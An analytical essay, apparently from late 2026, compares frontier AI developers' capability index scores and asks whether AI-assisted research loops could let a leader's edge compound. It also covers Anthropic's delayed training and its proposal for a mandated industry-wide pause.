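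A model can be seven months ahead of the trend without being seven months ahead of its rivals, which may also be above the trend. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview scored 165, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 162. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. OpenAI therefore nearly matched Mythos within weeks and clearly passed it within about six months. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at 160 in October, roughly level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

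The table of leaders leaves out Mythos because Epoch's main index has no score for it, so OpenAI appears to have led throughout the spring of 2026. OpenAI's widest lead of the year, 5.8 points, dates from 23 April, when Anthropic already had Mythos but was not selling it to the public. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released in June, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's best model. OpenAI may therefore have led only among released models that spring.

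### What public scores miss

Unreleased models matter more for compounding than released ones, because a developer can use its best internal model for research long before selling it. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that in November a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open for 18 years. Outsiders can't tell from public scores whether the gap between developers' internal models is larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

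Benchmarks also saturate, which can make a growing lead look like a shrinking one. Epoch reduces this problem by adding harder tests, but the new results can change old scores. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points when it took the lead, and by October its score was 169.

A single overall score can also hide which developer is ahead at the work that matters most. When GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, it had a record mathematics score of 170, but Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. AI research depends heavily on software engineering, so Anthropic may have had the stronger research loop while ranking second on the main index.

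Comparisons of all models together are even less useful for judging leads. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong discusses a chart on which models released around the same time have become more alike. This could partly be due to which models were tested. The 2023 data include several small free models that scored below 95, while most of the models tested in 2026 were among their developers' best.

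The hardest problem is that diffusion can hide a strong loop. Suppose a leader's better AI would by itself widen its lead by half each year, while staff moves, leaks and lessons from its products cut any lead by a third. The two effects cancel, so the lead stays the same size, as it would for a leader with no loop and no diffusion. But if both leaders no longer published research, sold their best models or lost staff to rivals, the lead of the one with the loop would start growing by half each year, while the other's would not change.

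Staff and ideas have moved between AI developers freely enough to help followers catch up. xAI hired its first researchers from established laboratories, and competitors learned from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models were worth building. The short leads since 2023 are therefore good evidence that followers can catch up under present conditions, but weak evidence about what would happen if leaders became much more secretive.

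People also did most of the research behind these models. Only the most recent releases could provide much evidence about AI systems that improve themselves, and there are only a handful of them.

### The position in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, five points above the previous record, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June, predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. A strengthening research loop could produce a jump like this, but so could one unusually good training run, and Bogaart and colleagues stress that this is a single data point.

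OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra within eight days. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Fable 5.2 on that index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Models from Google and Anthropic are only a few points further back. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, but found it weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the top scores on Epoch's index, but when Hong (2026) tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

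Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, up from only 157 for the company's newest model six weeks earlier. It was three points below the two models that then shared first place, and Mantell and Stewart note that Google had not been so close to the lead since February.

Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. At the recent pace, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, or a third of Fable 5.2's lead when it came out. Anthropic has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help improve future ones. Rivals have usually needed about three months to beat a new record, so a developer that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. Anthropic would risk much less if the law made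 every leading developer wait.
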